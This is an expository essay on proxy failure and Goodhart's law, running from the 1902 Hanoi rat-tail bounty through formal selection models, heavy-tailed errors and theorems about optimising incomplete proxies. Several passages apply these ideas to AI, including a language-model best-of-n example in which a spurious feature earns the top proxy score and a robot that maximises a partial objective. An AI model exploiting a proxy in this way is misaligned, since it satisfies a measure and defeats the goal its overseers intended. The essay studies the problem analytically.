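# How optimising a proxy can defeat the goal it stands for

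## What a proxy is, and why goals are pursued through one

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal when the goal is hard to observe or reward. Schools use test scores in place of learning, and universities use publication counts in place of good research. Proxy failure occurs when optimising the proxy makes it diverge from the goal. The proxy rises while the goal improves less, stays the same, or gets worse. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and researchers in management, education, biology and machine learning have their own names for it.

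### The Hanoi rat bounty

One of the better documented cases comes from Hanoi in 1902. Rats had settled in the sewers under the French quarter, and some came up through the toilets in French homes. Bubonic plague was spreading through Asia, and researchers had recently shown that rat fleas carry it, so the French colonial government wanted fewer rats. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, describe how officials first paid rat catchers for each corpse and then, when the corpses piled up and became a nuisance, for each tail.

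In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, the historian Michael Vann told Franceschini that he had found about a hundred identical forms in a French archive, listing the rats killed between April and July. The counts begin at a few hundred a day, but later entries, which Vann read out on the radio programme Freakonomics, reach 7,442 on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June. Even killing this many made no visible difference, since a pair of rats can produce 35 to 70 young a year, according to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*. The government then opened the bounty to every resident, at one cent a tail.

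Thousands of tails arrived, and after a while people also reported seeing live rats without tails. Residents were catching rats, cutting off their tails and releasing them to breed. Others smuggled rats in from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region. A health official found a rat farm while visiting a village just outside the city limits.

The effect on the rat population is less certain than most retellings suggest. Vann told Saigoneer that officials were furious because their spending was "actually increasing the number of rats in Hanoi", but nobody had counted the living rats, so the size of the increase is unknown. John and colleagues add that residents freed their worthless rats when the scheme ended, and that the population surged. Vann mentions no such release in these interviews. The more famous story about a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi, the source of the phrase "cobra effect",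 ends with a similar release, and the detail may have come from there.

A goal here means the state of affairs that a person, organisation or system is meant to bring about. In Hanoi, the goal was a city with fewer rats, and the proxy was the number of rat corpses, and later of rat tails. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects or pushes for higher values of the proxy. This pressure rose sharply when the government extended its offer from a few catchers to the whole city.

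### Regulators, agents and the causes of a proxy

John and colleagues want a vocabulary that also covers cases involving no cheating, or no thought at all. They call the part of a system that pursues the goal the regulator. It works by giving feedback, such as payment, promotion or selection, to what they call agents. An agent only needs to have more than one way of producing the proxy, so it need not be conscious.

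| Case | Regulator | Goal | Proxy | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 1902 | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Tails delivered | Residents |
| School testing | Government, funders | Knowledge and skills | Test scores | Teachers, schools |
| Vietnam War | Government, military leaders | Victory | Body count | Soldiers |
| Academic science | Funders, universities | Good research | Publication metrics | Researchers |
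| Marsupial birth | Mother | Healthy offspring | Speed in reaching a teat | Newborns |

Some marsupials bear more young than the mother has teats. In 1920, the biologist Hartman observed 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret this race as a way of screening the young for quality. But marsupial newborns have exceptionally strong forearms, and a weak one that has put its growth into them will beat a healthier sibling that has grown evenly. Selection favours whatever wins the race, so the newborn needs no plan to deceive its mother. John and colleagues extend the same scheme to the brain, with dopamine as a proxy for value.

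This generality has a drawback. The colonial government's goal is on record, but a peahen choosing a mate has no stated goal, so the biologist supplies one. Whether a peacock's tail counts as a failed proxy then depends on the goal the biologist chose. If the goal is fit offspring, a showy tail that is no longer linked to fitness has failed. Someone who agrees with Darwin that animals can select for beauty itself will see no failure.

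The account centres on a causal diagram that includes three kinds of action. Some advance the goal without affecting the proxy (c1), some advance both (c2), and some raise only the proxy (c3). A Hanoi resident who cleared away the refuse that rats eat would have been doing c1, but would have had no tail to hand in. Killing a city rat and handing in its tail is c2. Cutting off the tail and releasing the rat is c3.

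The regulator pays for the proxy to get more of c2, but the payment rewards c3 just as well, and c3 is often easier. In Hanoi, the tail of a released rat earned the same cent as the tail of a dead one, and the released rat went on to breed more rats with tails. Effort therefore shifts towards c3, and some of it may come from c1, because time spent on tails leaves less for clearing refuse. People in Hanoi also farmed rats for their tails, which damaged the goal directly by adding more rats. John and colleagues note that the basic diagram would need an extra, inhibitory arrow to show this.

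John and colleagues expect pressure towards failure wherever the feedback has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to contain many causes of the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. Higher stakes bring more pressure. Ingenuity helps the agents but isn't necessary, since random variation will eventually produce such a cause if something keeps selecting for the proxy. The claim about complexity is less secure. They offer it as a hypothesis that has not yet been rigorously tested, and it is hard to see how one would count the causal routes to a proxy before the agents have found them.

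### Why regulators settle for proxies

Paying for rat tails invites people to farm rats, and the obvious remedy is to pay for a fall in the number of rats instead. John and colleagues give three reasons why it is seldom possible to reward a goal directly in this way.

The first reason for using a proxy is that regulators usually cannot observe the goal. The government in Hanoi could not keep a running count of the city's rats. Even with a perfect count, it would not have known whom to pay, because a fall in the city's total is not any one person's work, and each resident benefits from the others' hunting whether or not he hunts himself. It could pay for tails, because one person can hand over a tail and a clerk can count it.

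Capturing a complex goal perfectly in a proxy would also require predicting everything an agent might do and everything that might follow from it. Real proxies reflect the limited range of circumstances that their designers have met or in which they evolved. Chance alone would eventually carry the world outside that range, but rewarding a proxy makes this happen sooner because it leads agents to look for circumstances in which they can satisfy the proxy without serving the goal. For example, people in Hanoi had no reason to farm rats until the government began to buy rat tails.

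The remaining reason is that a regulator has to choose. Choosing consistently requires, among other things, that a regulator who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Options ordered this way can be placed on a single scale by giving each a number u, so that u(A) > u(B) > u(C). That single number may summarise a lot of information. John and colleagues concede that not every goal has this form, and cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on collective choice.

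This last argument shows that a consistent chooser acts as if following one scale, but not that the scale must be inaccurate, since a scale that tracked the goal exactly would also meet the requirement. The inaccuracy comes from limited observation and foresight. The need to rank options matters because it makes every decision depend on the same scale, including its errors.

### From Goodhart's remark to Goodhart's law

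The idea has no single discoverer. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described "goal displacement", in which officials come to treat a means as an end. Kerr's 1975 management article was titled "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". John and colleagues retell a case from the same period, in which the manufacturer Lincoln Electric paid its typists by the keystroke and they apparently took to tapping one key repeatedly during their lunch hours. The psychologist Donald Campbell's law, usually cited to 1979, holds that the more heavily decisions rely on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt both the indicator and the process it monitors. School testing has become the standard example.

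Charles Goodhart was writing only about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the quantity of money, an intermediate variable they might be able to manage. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that governments had chosen as targets. He remarked on it at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings the following year, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law. In his words, "any observed statistical regularity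 will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

Most people know a different version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997 when discussing accountability in education. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the reformulation to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Strathern.

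The two sentences make different claims. Goodhart says that a regularity, meaning a relationship between two quantities, will *tend* to collapse, while Strathern writes about a single measure and omits "tend". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the original concerns relationships that are genuine but depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. If the institutions change, for instance because a target is introduced, people have reasons to act differently. Goodhart thought that this also applied to the authorities, who may alter their own conduct or overlook manipulation so that they can announce a success. He and Hennessy (2023) quoted the 1975 wording unchanged in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*.

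Goodhart claimed little for the evidence. He calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and he acknowledges that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed these relationships anyway. A measure chosen because it had been the steadiest of several will also probably look less steady afterwards, even if nobody reacts to the target. The breakdowns of the 1970s therefore fit Goodhart's law, but they could also have had these other causes.

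### Imperfect proxies and failing ones

Every proxy is imperfect, but proxy failure in the strict sense occurs only when optimising the proxy widens the gap between it and the goal. The kill counts of May 1902 were already a poor guide to the number of rats left alive, because breeding could replace the dead even if every catcher was honest. The tail bounty widened the gap by changing where tails came from, so that a given number of tails stood for fewer dead rats than before.

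Telling the two apart requires an independent measure of the goal. Hanoi had no such measure, but Fort Benning, an American army base in Georgia, did. In 2007 the base began paying hunters $40 for the tail of each wild pig. Robert Holtfreter, a wildlife researcher who was monitoring the scheme, told Freakonomics that he had estimated the population at about 1,000. A year and a half later hunters had reported more kills than that, yet his tracking and trapping data indicated that the number of pigs had grown. Some hunters had evidently tried to buy tails from pig farms and meat processors, which helps to explain why the count was too high but not why there were more pigs. The likelier causes of the increase are the end of a drought and the leftover food that the base gave away as bait. The count had certainly stopped tracking the goal, but people pursuing the bounty caused only part of the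 failure.

A proxy can fail to different degrees. Let G be the value of the goal and M the value of the proxy, and suppose that someone accepts only options whose proxy value exceeds a threshold m. Raising m is a simple model of stronger optimisation. The proxy remains useful as long as raising m increases E[G | M > m], the average value of the goal among the accepted options. In a weak Goodhart effect, this average stops rising as m increases further, and in a strong one it falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang set out a weak and a strong version in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise distinguishes optimisation that has become useless from optimisation that is harmful.

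Formal definitions vary somewhat. Majka and El-Mhamdi's table uses "strong" only when the goal falls to its minimum, and "weak" whenever it stays below some ceiling short of its maximum. They also describe a "benign" case, where the correlation between M and G disappears among the top scorers but the goal keeps improving as the cutoff for M rises. A vanished correlation therefore does not prove that a measure has become worthless. Nor does a positive correlation in past data show that the option with the highest M also has the highest G, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, while denying that every proxy turns harmful or that stronger optimisation always hurts. The outcome depends on the measure, the options, the setting and the mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of mechanism.

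John and colleagues chose the term "proxy failure" by analogy with "market failure", to mean a divergence between proxy and goal rather than a total breakdown. Many things can limit the divergence. Some biological signals depend so directly on an animal's condition that the animal cannot fake them. School grades can inflate for years and still rank pupils, because employers and universities raise their requirements to match. A regulator may also be able to tolerate some noise.

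John and colleagues argue that the strongest check is pressure on the regulator itself. A company whose performance indicators drift too far from what keeps it in business loses money and may go under, so bad indicators tend not to last. Without such pressure, they can persist for a long time. The usual illustration is a story, which John and colleagues call apocryphal, about a Soviet factory with no customers who could refuse to buy. When the authorities rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, it produced millions of flimsy ones. When they switched to weight, it made a single enormous nail.

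## Why selecting on a measure can lose the goal

People in Hanoi changed their behaviour to earn the bounty. Choosing the highest score from a fixed list can also defeat the goal, even when nobody reacts to the measure. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms by which a proxy can fail in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant later gave each one a definition and a simple model. They call the mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect a basketball team that recruits by height as a proxy for playing ability.

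### Four mechanisms

In regressional Goodhart, the score mixes the goal with error, so selecting for a high score also selects for high error. The tallest recruit in a large pool is probably a good basketball player but probably not the best one, because ability depends on much besides height. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when very high proxy values lie outside the range where the relationship between proxy and goal was observed. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. His height came from a pituitary disorder, so the trend linking height to ability among ordinary basketball players was no guide to his ability. Sometimes the formula is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a relationship that bends beyond the data. In other cases the process itself changes, as when a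 wind gauge starts to under-read in winds stronger than it was designed for.

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, so it does not affect a regulator who only selects among existing candidates without changing the causes. A coach who issues thick-soled shoes raises his players' measured height without improving their ability. A person who avoids the doctor because healthy people have few diagnoses makes the same mistake. The problem does not depend on ignorance. Builders who understand the wind perfectly may still slow it by crowding windmills into a windy area. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe two school tests whose results correlate because both draw on general exam skill. If a teacher drills that skill, results on both tests may improve, but a pupil's score on one will probably predict less about the other.

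In adversarial Goodhart, other agents exploit the proxy for their own purposes. A player who knows that scouts want height can get measured first thing in the morning, before a day on his feet compresses his spine. Manheim and Garrabrant use "cobra effect" only for cases where the regulator created the motive by offering a reward, as the government did in Hanoi.

An agent can also hijack a selection without any reward. Suppose an agency that wants its own loyalists hired draws up a shortlist for an employer. The employer will hire whoever scores highest at interview, and each score is the sum of competence and charm. The agency ranks candidates by loyalty multiplied by charm, measuring both relative to the average, so its shortlist mixes charming loyalists with charmless opponents (the product of two negative numbers is positive). The list as a whole need not favour loyalists, but the top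 scorer will probably be a charming loyalist.

The mechanisms often occur together. A rat farm, for example, is an adversarial response that works by causal means, because the farmer produces tails in a way the officials had not considered.

### The best of a thousand candidates

In a simple model of the regressional case, each candidate has a goal value G and an error X, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The regulator sees only the proxy, M = G + X, whose correlation with the goal is about 0.71.

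The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24. The proxy has a standard deviation of √2, so the best proxy score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Goal and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of that score on average, which gives the winning candidate a goal value of about 2.3. A regulator who could see the goal itself would have found a candidate with a goal value of about 3.2 on average.

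| Candidates | Best proxy score | Goal value of that candidate | Best goal value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The regulator with 1,000 candidates has missed out on 0.9 and, if he took the score at face value, will also get 2.3 less than he expected. Yet selecting has done no harm, because the goal still rises slowly with the number of candidates, and the top scorer is still the best choice anyone could make from the scores alone.

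If the error has a different variance, the goal's share of the winning score is ρ², the square of the correlation between proxy and goal. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calls the rest of the score, a share of 1 − ρ², "pure gaming" and emphasises that it grows without bound. This description is misleading because nobody in this model is gaming anything, and the genuine gain also grows without bound, in a constant ratio to the rest.

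Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider a decision-maker who estimates the value of several alternatives and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the chosen alternative's estimate will be too high on average, because overestimating an alternative makes it more likely to be chosen. Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the optimiser's curse. If all the alternatives are worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85 with three alternatives and about 2 with 30.

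The optimizer's curse weakens as the alternatives become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the results of a faulty simulation. When the true values of the three alternatives lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, up from the 0.22 originally reported. The decision-maker still picks the best alternative 73% of the time.

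So the curse distorts the forecast, but the choice may be perfectly good, as the statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) states explicitly. A wrong forecast can still be expensive if someone acts on it. In the closely related winner's curse, the contractor who bids lowest for a job has probably underestimated its cost and is then bound by the price.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to shrink each estimate towards the value expected before measuring. In the example with 1,000 candidates, this means halving every score, which turns the winner's 4.6 into an accurate 2.3. Halving doesn't change the order, so the regulator chooses the same candidate but no longer overestimates that candidate's goal value. The correction can change the choice when some measurements are noisier than others. A candidate who scores 4 on a measure with error variance 3 has an expected goal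 value of 4/(1 + 3) = 1. One who scores 3 on a measure with error variance 0.5 has an expected goal value of 3/(1 + 0.5) = 2, and is the better choice.

### Errors with heavy tails

Shrinking scores in this way requires knowing how the errors are distributed, including the very large ones. Under a normal distribution, values rapidly become rarer as they get more extreme. Suppose G and X are independent standard normal variables that add up to 10. An even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as 0 and 10, because one value of 10 is so much rarer than two values of 5.

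Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, consider a heavy-tailed distribution, whose density falls off only as exp(−√|x|). If two independent draws from it add up to 10, a split of 0 and 10 is nearly four times as likely as a split of 5 and 5. When a proxy is the sum of the goal and an error, both heavy-tailed, a high score therefore usually comes from one large component. If the error has a heavier tail than the goal, that component is almost always the error.

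The earlier example shows the effect when the goal stays standard normal but the error has a density of 2/(π(1 + x²)²), a rescaled form of Student's t distribution with the same mean and variance as the original error. The proxy still has a correlation of 0.71 with the goal.

| Proxy score | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
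| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

With 1,000 candidates, the top score exceeds 7 about half the time, and a candidate who scores 7 has an expected goal value of only 0.6. The regulator would do better to choose someone who scored 3. This problem isn't visible in the middle of the range, and at a score of 2 the heavy-tailed proxy even looks like the better of the two.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for several pairs of distributions, always assuming that the proxy M is the goal G plus an independent error X. They select the top fraction α of candidates by proxy and study how the correlation between M and G within that group changes as α shrinks. They call the Goodhart effect weak if the correlation goes to about zero and strong if it turns negative.

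In their simplest theorem, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. Once the cutoff is above 1, no candidate can pass without some error, and raising the cutoff by a given amount removes the same fraction of the remaining candidates at every goal value. The mix of candidates therefore stays the same, so further selection neither raises nor lowers the average goal, which is about 0.9 if the errors average 0.1.

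When goal and error are both normal, the effect is benign, and the correlation among the top scorers fades extremely slowly.

Strong effects appear when the error follows a power law, with a density proportional to x^(−β). An error known to exceed x then exceeds it by x/(β − 2) on average, so the average excess grows with x. With β = 3.5 and a cutoff of 2, for example, candidates with a goal value of 0 need an error above 2 to pass, and those who pass score 3.3 on average. Candidates with a goal value of 1 need an error above 1, and those who pass score 2.7 on average. Among those who pass, the worse candidates therefore tend to have higher scores. As the cutoff rises, the average goal value first improves, then falls steeply back to what it was without selection.

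If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on whether the goal or the error has the thicker tail. When the goal does, the proxy becomes more reliable among the highest scores, and its correlation with the goal there approaches 1. An error with a much thicker tail eventually makes that correlation negative, though this may require very strict selection. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the strong effect appears only when the regulator accepts about one candidate in four million.

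They also use the correlation, ρ, to derive a rough warning against accepting a smaller fraction than √(ρ⁻² − 1). By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 would permit choosing roughly the top half, and choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is far too strict as a general rule because it assumes a bounded goal and a power-law error. With normally distributed errors, a correlation of 0.71 was enough to make picking one candidate in a thousand worthwhile.

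*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) covers wider families of distributions, again assuming the error is independent of the goal. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the goal's average value above the cutoff approaches the population average as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

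They call the first outcome catastrophic, but a reader of the earlier post by Thomas and Kwa objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad. The objection is fair for most purposes. If the error is independent of the goal, applying a cutoff cannot lower the average goal value below its starting point, because a candidate with a higher goal value needs less luck to pass and so is at least as likely to pass.

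### Errors that depend on the goal

Selection can do worse than chance only if the error is related to the goal. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. Two ordinary answers, of quality 0.9 and 0.6, each appear 49% of the time. The third has a quality of only 0.4 and appears 2% of the time, but a spurious feature gives it the highest proxy score, 0.64, compared with 0.62 and 0.48 for the other two.

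Proxy and quality have a correlation of about 0.88 across answers as they normally occur. Suppose someone draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Average quality rises from 0.74 for a single draw to 0.84 for the top scorer of four, then falls to 0.73 for the top scorer of twenty and 0.47 for the top scorer of a hundred, because a hundred draws are very likely to include the rare bad answer. This is a small example of extremal Goodhart, which can occur without infinite tails.

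Majka and El-Mhamdi work out what happens to the theorems without independence, in two settings. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For high cutoffs the average goal is then approximately

E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If the goal and the error are jointly normal, a proxy that helps at ordinary scores also helps at extreme ones, even when the two are dependent. Dependence only changes the slope. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, each extra point of proxy brings on average 0.8 points of goal if the goal and the error are independent, 0.71 if c = 0.25, and a full point if c = −0.25. Majka and El-Mhamdi require the goal to vary more than the error, which guarantees a positive slope. The slope is negative only if a + c is negative, but then the proxy is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and nobody would have chosen it.

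Their other setting gives a much worse result. The goal is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, and candidates with lower goal values have longer error tails. Overall, the error follows a power law with shape parameter b (no longer the variance). Among candidates whose error is more than ten times its minimum, the average goal value is 1/100 if b = 3 and 1/1,000 if b = 4. As the cutoff rises, this average falls towards zero, the lowest possible value, so choosing at random would be far better.

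A larger b gives the error a lighter tail, so in this example a lighter tail makes things worse, which reverses the pattern under independence. Large errors are rarer when b is larger, but a candidate who has one is more certain to have a low goal value. The example proves that this can happen, but it was constructed for that purpose and isn't evidence of how often real errors have this form.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a setting in which stricter selection on the measure makes the average value of the goal fall without limit, even though the measure's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. This happens when the errors have the thickest tails among the worst candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how far users' tastes will shift towards what they are shown. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm,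 the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score was 56,539. The researchers don't consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems.

Light-tailed errors do not protect the goal when they are not independent of it. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the goal has a standard normal distribution. The proxy measures it exactly except when the goal lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with variance 4. The proxy is unbiased, and for excellent candidates it is more accurate than it would be with independent errors. But mediocre candidates with lucky errors clear a high cutoff far more often than excellent candidates do on merit, so mediocre candidates fill the top places. As the cutoff rises, the average goal value among those selected approaches 1, not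 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because mediocre candidates near the upper edge of their range pass most easily. Their point still holds, since the average would rise without limit if the errors were independent and of the same size.

How much these theorems apply to real proxies therefore depends mostly on whether X is independent of G. Any proxy can be written as M = G + X, because X is defined as the difference between M and G. Independence is a much stronger assumption, and one commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post thought it implausible for the cases people worry about. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but in a world with more lifelike dummies than humans they would indicate nothing, and the error would look nothing like random noise. Competition for a fixed budget is another common source of dependence. The theorems also treat optimisation as a choice among candidates that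 already exist, so they leave out the causal and adversarial mechanisms.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes from this work that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The premise has some support, since a failure that begins at one candidate in four million won't show up in a sample of a thousand. But the paper treats strong failure as the plausible default, and the theorems don't provide a probability for that. They show only that some tails lead to collapse and others to unlimited improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* more modestly recommends testing a proxy under the same selection pressure that it will have to guide.

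### When agents inflate the proxy

So far, the candidates have not responded to the measure. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022), any proxy that decides a competition becomes a target for the competitors. Once some of them find an easy way to raise their scores, too many pass the old cutoff, so the regulator raises it. Competitors who had not inflated their scores now fail, although they are as good as before, so they have to start inflating too. Scores rise again, and the regulator raises the cutoff again.

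Such a race can go on for a long time without making the proxy any less informative. If every candidate in the thousand adds 2 points to the score, the best score rises from 4.6 to 6.6, but the order stays the same and the winner still has a goal value of 2.3. Suppose instead that candidates differ in their ability to inflate their scores, and that this ability is unrelated to the goal and adds a variance of 2 to the scores. The best score is then about 6.5, but the winner's goal value is only a quarter of that, or 1.6. The top scores in the two cases are almost identical, so the regulator cannot tell from them whether scores have merely risen or the proxy has become much less informative.

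An inflated signal stays informative when everyone inflates by about the same amount, or when better candidates can inflate more, as long as scores don't bunch at the top of the scale. Suppose three pupils deserve marks of 60, 70 and 80. If teachers add 15 to everyone's mark, a university can raise its requirement from 70 to 85 and admit the same two pupils. If teachers add another 15 and marks stop at 100, the pupils receive 90, 100 and 100, and the university can no longer tell the best from the second best. Even inflation that preserves the order may waste effort, because everyone has to work harder at the proxy to keep the same place.

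Regulators can raise the required standard, and they can also add tests. John and colleagues list inflation and growing elaboration among the predictable consequences of this contest. Biologists have proposed an example in tanagers, a family of songbirds that are often brightly coloured. Some males get their red plumage from carotenoids, which are pigments in their food, so a deep red may show a female that a male is healthy. *Microstructures amplify carotenoid plumage signals in tanagers* (2021) reports that male feathers also have elaborate microstructures that make the same pigment look more saturated.

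On the paper's interpretation, females in effect test males for quality, and selection favours males that pass by any means, including an amplifier that needs no extra carotenoid. Red then becomes less informative about health, and selection favours females that respond to another sign of quality. The paper calls this a "proxy treadmill". This history is inferred from the observed microstructures. If all the males of a species had equally good amplifiers, the reddest would still be the one with the most pigment, and females would have little to gain from a new test.

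## What happens to the things the measure leaves out

An accurate measure can still fail if it covers only part of the goal. A step counter may record every step correctly, but health also depends on sleep, diet and other things. An unmeasured feature is anything that matters to the goal but that the proxy does not register. In the models of selection, each candidate's error was fixed before selection began. When there are unmeasured features, optimisation can widen the gap between proxy and goal by drawing time, money or attention away from them.

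### A shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a robot an incomplete list of what the person cares about, though mathematically the optimiser need not be a robot. A state of the world is a list of L numerical features, and the goal value U rises whenever any feature rises. Raising a feature also uses up a limited resource. A cost function C, which increases with every feature, measures this use, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Each feature also has a lower bound. The proxy depends on only J of the L features, where J < L, and the robot changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as the resource allows.

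If this process settles on a final state, every unmeasured feature ends up at its lower bound. Suppose the proxy has reached its maximum while some unmeasured feature is still above its bound. Lowering that feature slightly would free some of the resource without changing the proxy. Using the freed resource on a measured feature would then raise the proxy, so it could not have been at its maximum.

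The proof holds whatever route the optimiser takes, but it assumes that lowering any unmeasured feature frees resources that can raise a measured one. In Hanoi, for example, time taken from clearing refuse raised the measured feature. Some unmeasured features don't compete with measured ones for resources. A school that wants higher test scores has no reason to cut down the trees in its playground, unless it can use the land or sell the timber.

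The philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem also covers a proxy that was never part of the goal. Suppose the goal is x alone, and people measure y because it has risen and fallen with x in the past. If x and y draw on the same resource, maximising y drives x to its minimum, however strong the correlation used to be.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' interactions, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The goal value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and interactions. In the simulation, the goal value rises, levels off and then falls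 below its starting level. This eventually happens whichever two features the designers choose. If no feature can go below zero, revenue and interactions end at about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1, while an even split would put all four features at 5, for a total of 20. These numbers are invented, so the simulation is not evidence about any actual service.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the final state in their theorem "may not even be suboptimal", because reducing the unmeasured features to their minimum is bad only if they were worth more than what replaced them.

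### Why the starting point decides

Neth works through a case with two features, happiness x and beauty y. The goal value is x + y, and neither feature can fall below zero. The resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

so each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising x pushes y to zero, which leaves 2^x = 19 and x ≈ 4.25. The goal value there is also 4.25.

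Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a goal value of 6. This takes up 16 of the 20 units, so an optimiser that uses the spare units first can raise x to 3.58 without changing y, which raises the goal value to 6.58. After that, raising x further requires lowering y. When x reaches 4, y has fallen to 2 and the goal value is back at 6. Raising x by the last 0.25 lowers y from 2 to 0, and the goal value ends at 4.25.

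A path that starts at (2, 2) has an initial goal value of 4. This state uses only 8 units, so x can rise to 4 before y has to fall, and the goal value reaches 6. It then drops to 4.25 as before, but that is still higher than 4. Both paths include a strong Goodhart effect after the peak, and both end in the same state. Whether optimisation raises or lowers the goal value overall therefore depends on whether it started below or above 4.25.

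Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition under which optimising any partial proxy is sure to end badly, and proposed compactness. The condition concerns the set of states that the resource limit permits, ignoring the lower bounds, and whose goal value is at least u. This set must be compact for every u, which here means that no feature can rise or fall without limit within it. They prove that the condition holds exactly when, for any partial proxy and any goal value u, however low, optimisation leaves the goal value at or below u so long as an unmeasured feature has a low enough lower bound.

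The example with happiness and beauty limits how far beauty can fall. If beauty could fall a further 10 units, to −10, maximising happiness would bring happiness to about 4.32 and the goal value to about −5.7. The further loss of beauty would add 0.07 units of happiness.

Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm it guarantees depends on lower bounds that may not exist. In the example, beauty cannot fall below zero, and a world that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off even though the condition holds. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every goal whose value has a lower limit. If u lies below that limit, every feasible state has a goal value of at least u, including states in which some feature is arbitrarily low. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which maps the totals to values between 0 and 1 without changing their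 order. Maximising happiness still leads from (3, 3) to the same worse corner, but the condition no longer holds.

Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that maximises the goal value, at least one unmeasured feature is above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmeasured feature is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worse than the present one.

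Under Minimal Balance, maximising the proxy cannot produce the best possible state, though it may still improve on the present. Under the stronger condition, Actual Balance, the goal value eventually falls below its starting level. Minimal Balance holds in the example from either starting point, since the best state contains 3.32 units of beauty. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but fails at (2, 2), because a world with no beauty can reach a goal value of 4.25. Neither condition requires a numerical scale of value, since Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best and Actual Balance only on how states rank.

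Actual Balance comes close to assuming its own conclusion. The theorem shows that the feature will end at its minimum, and the condition is that this would be worse than the present, so any real case depends on whether the condition holds. Neth considers an academic department that maximises its number of publications. If its current papers have some significance, and no quantity of trivial papers could make up for losing that significance, the department meets the condition. Neth also appeals to Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence before learning why someone put it up. This is a good reason for caution where present arrangements already work fairly well, but a weaker one where they waste most of what is available, as at (2, 2).

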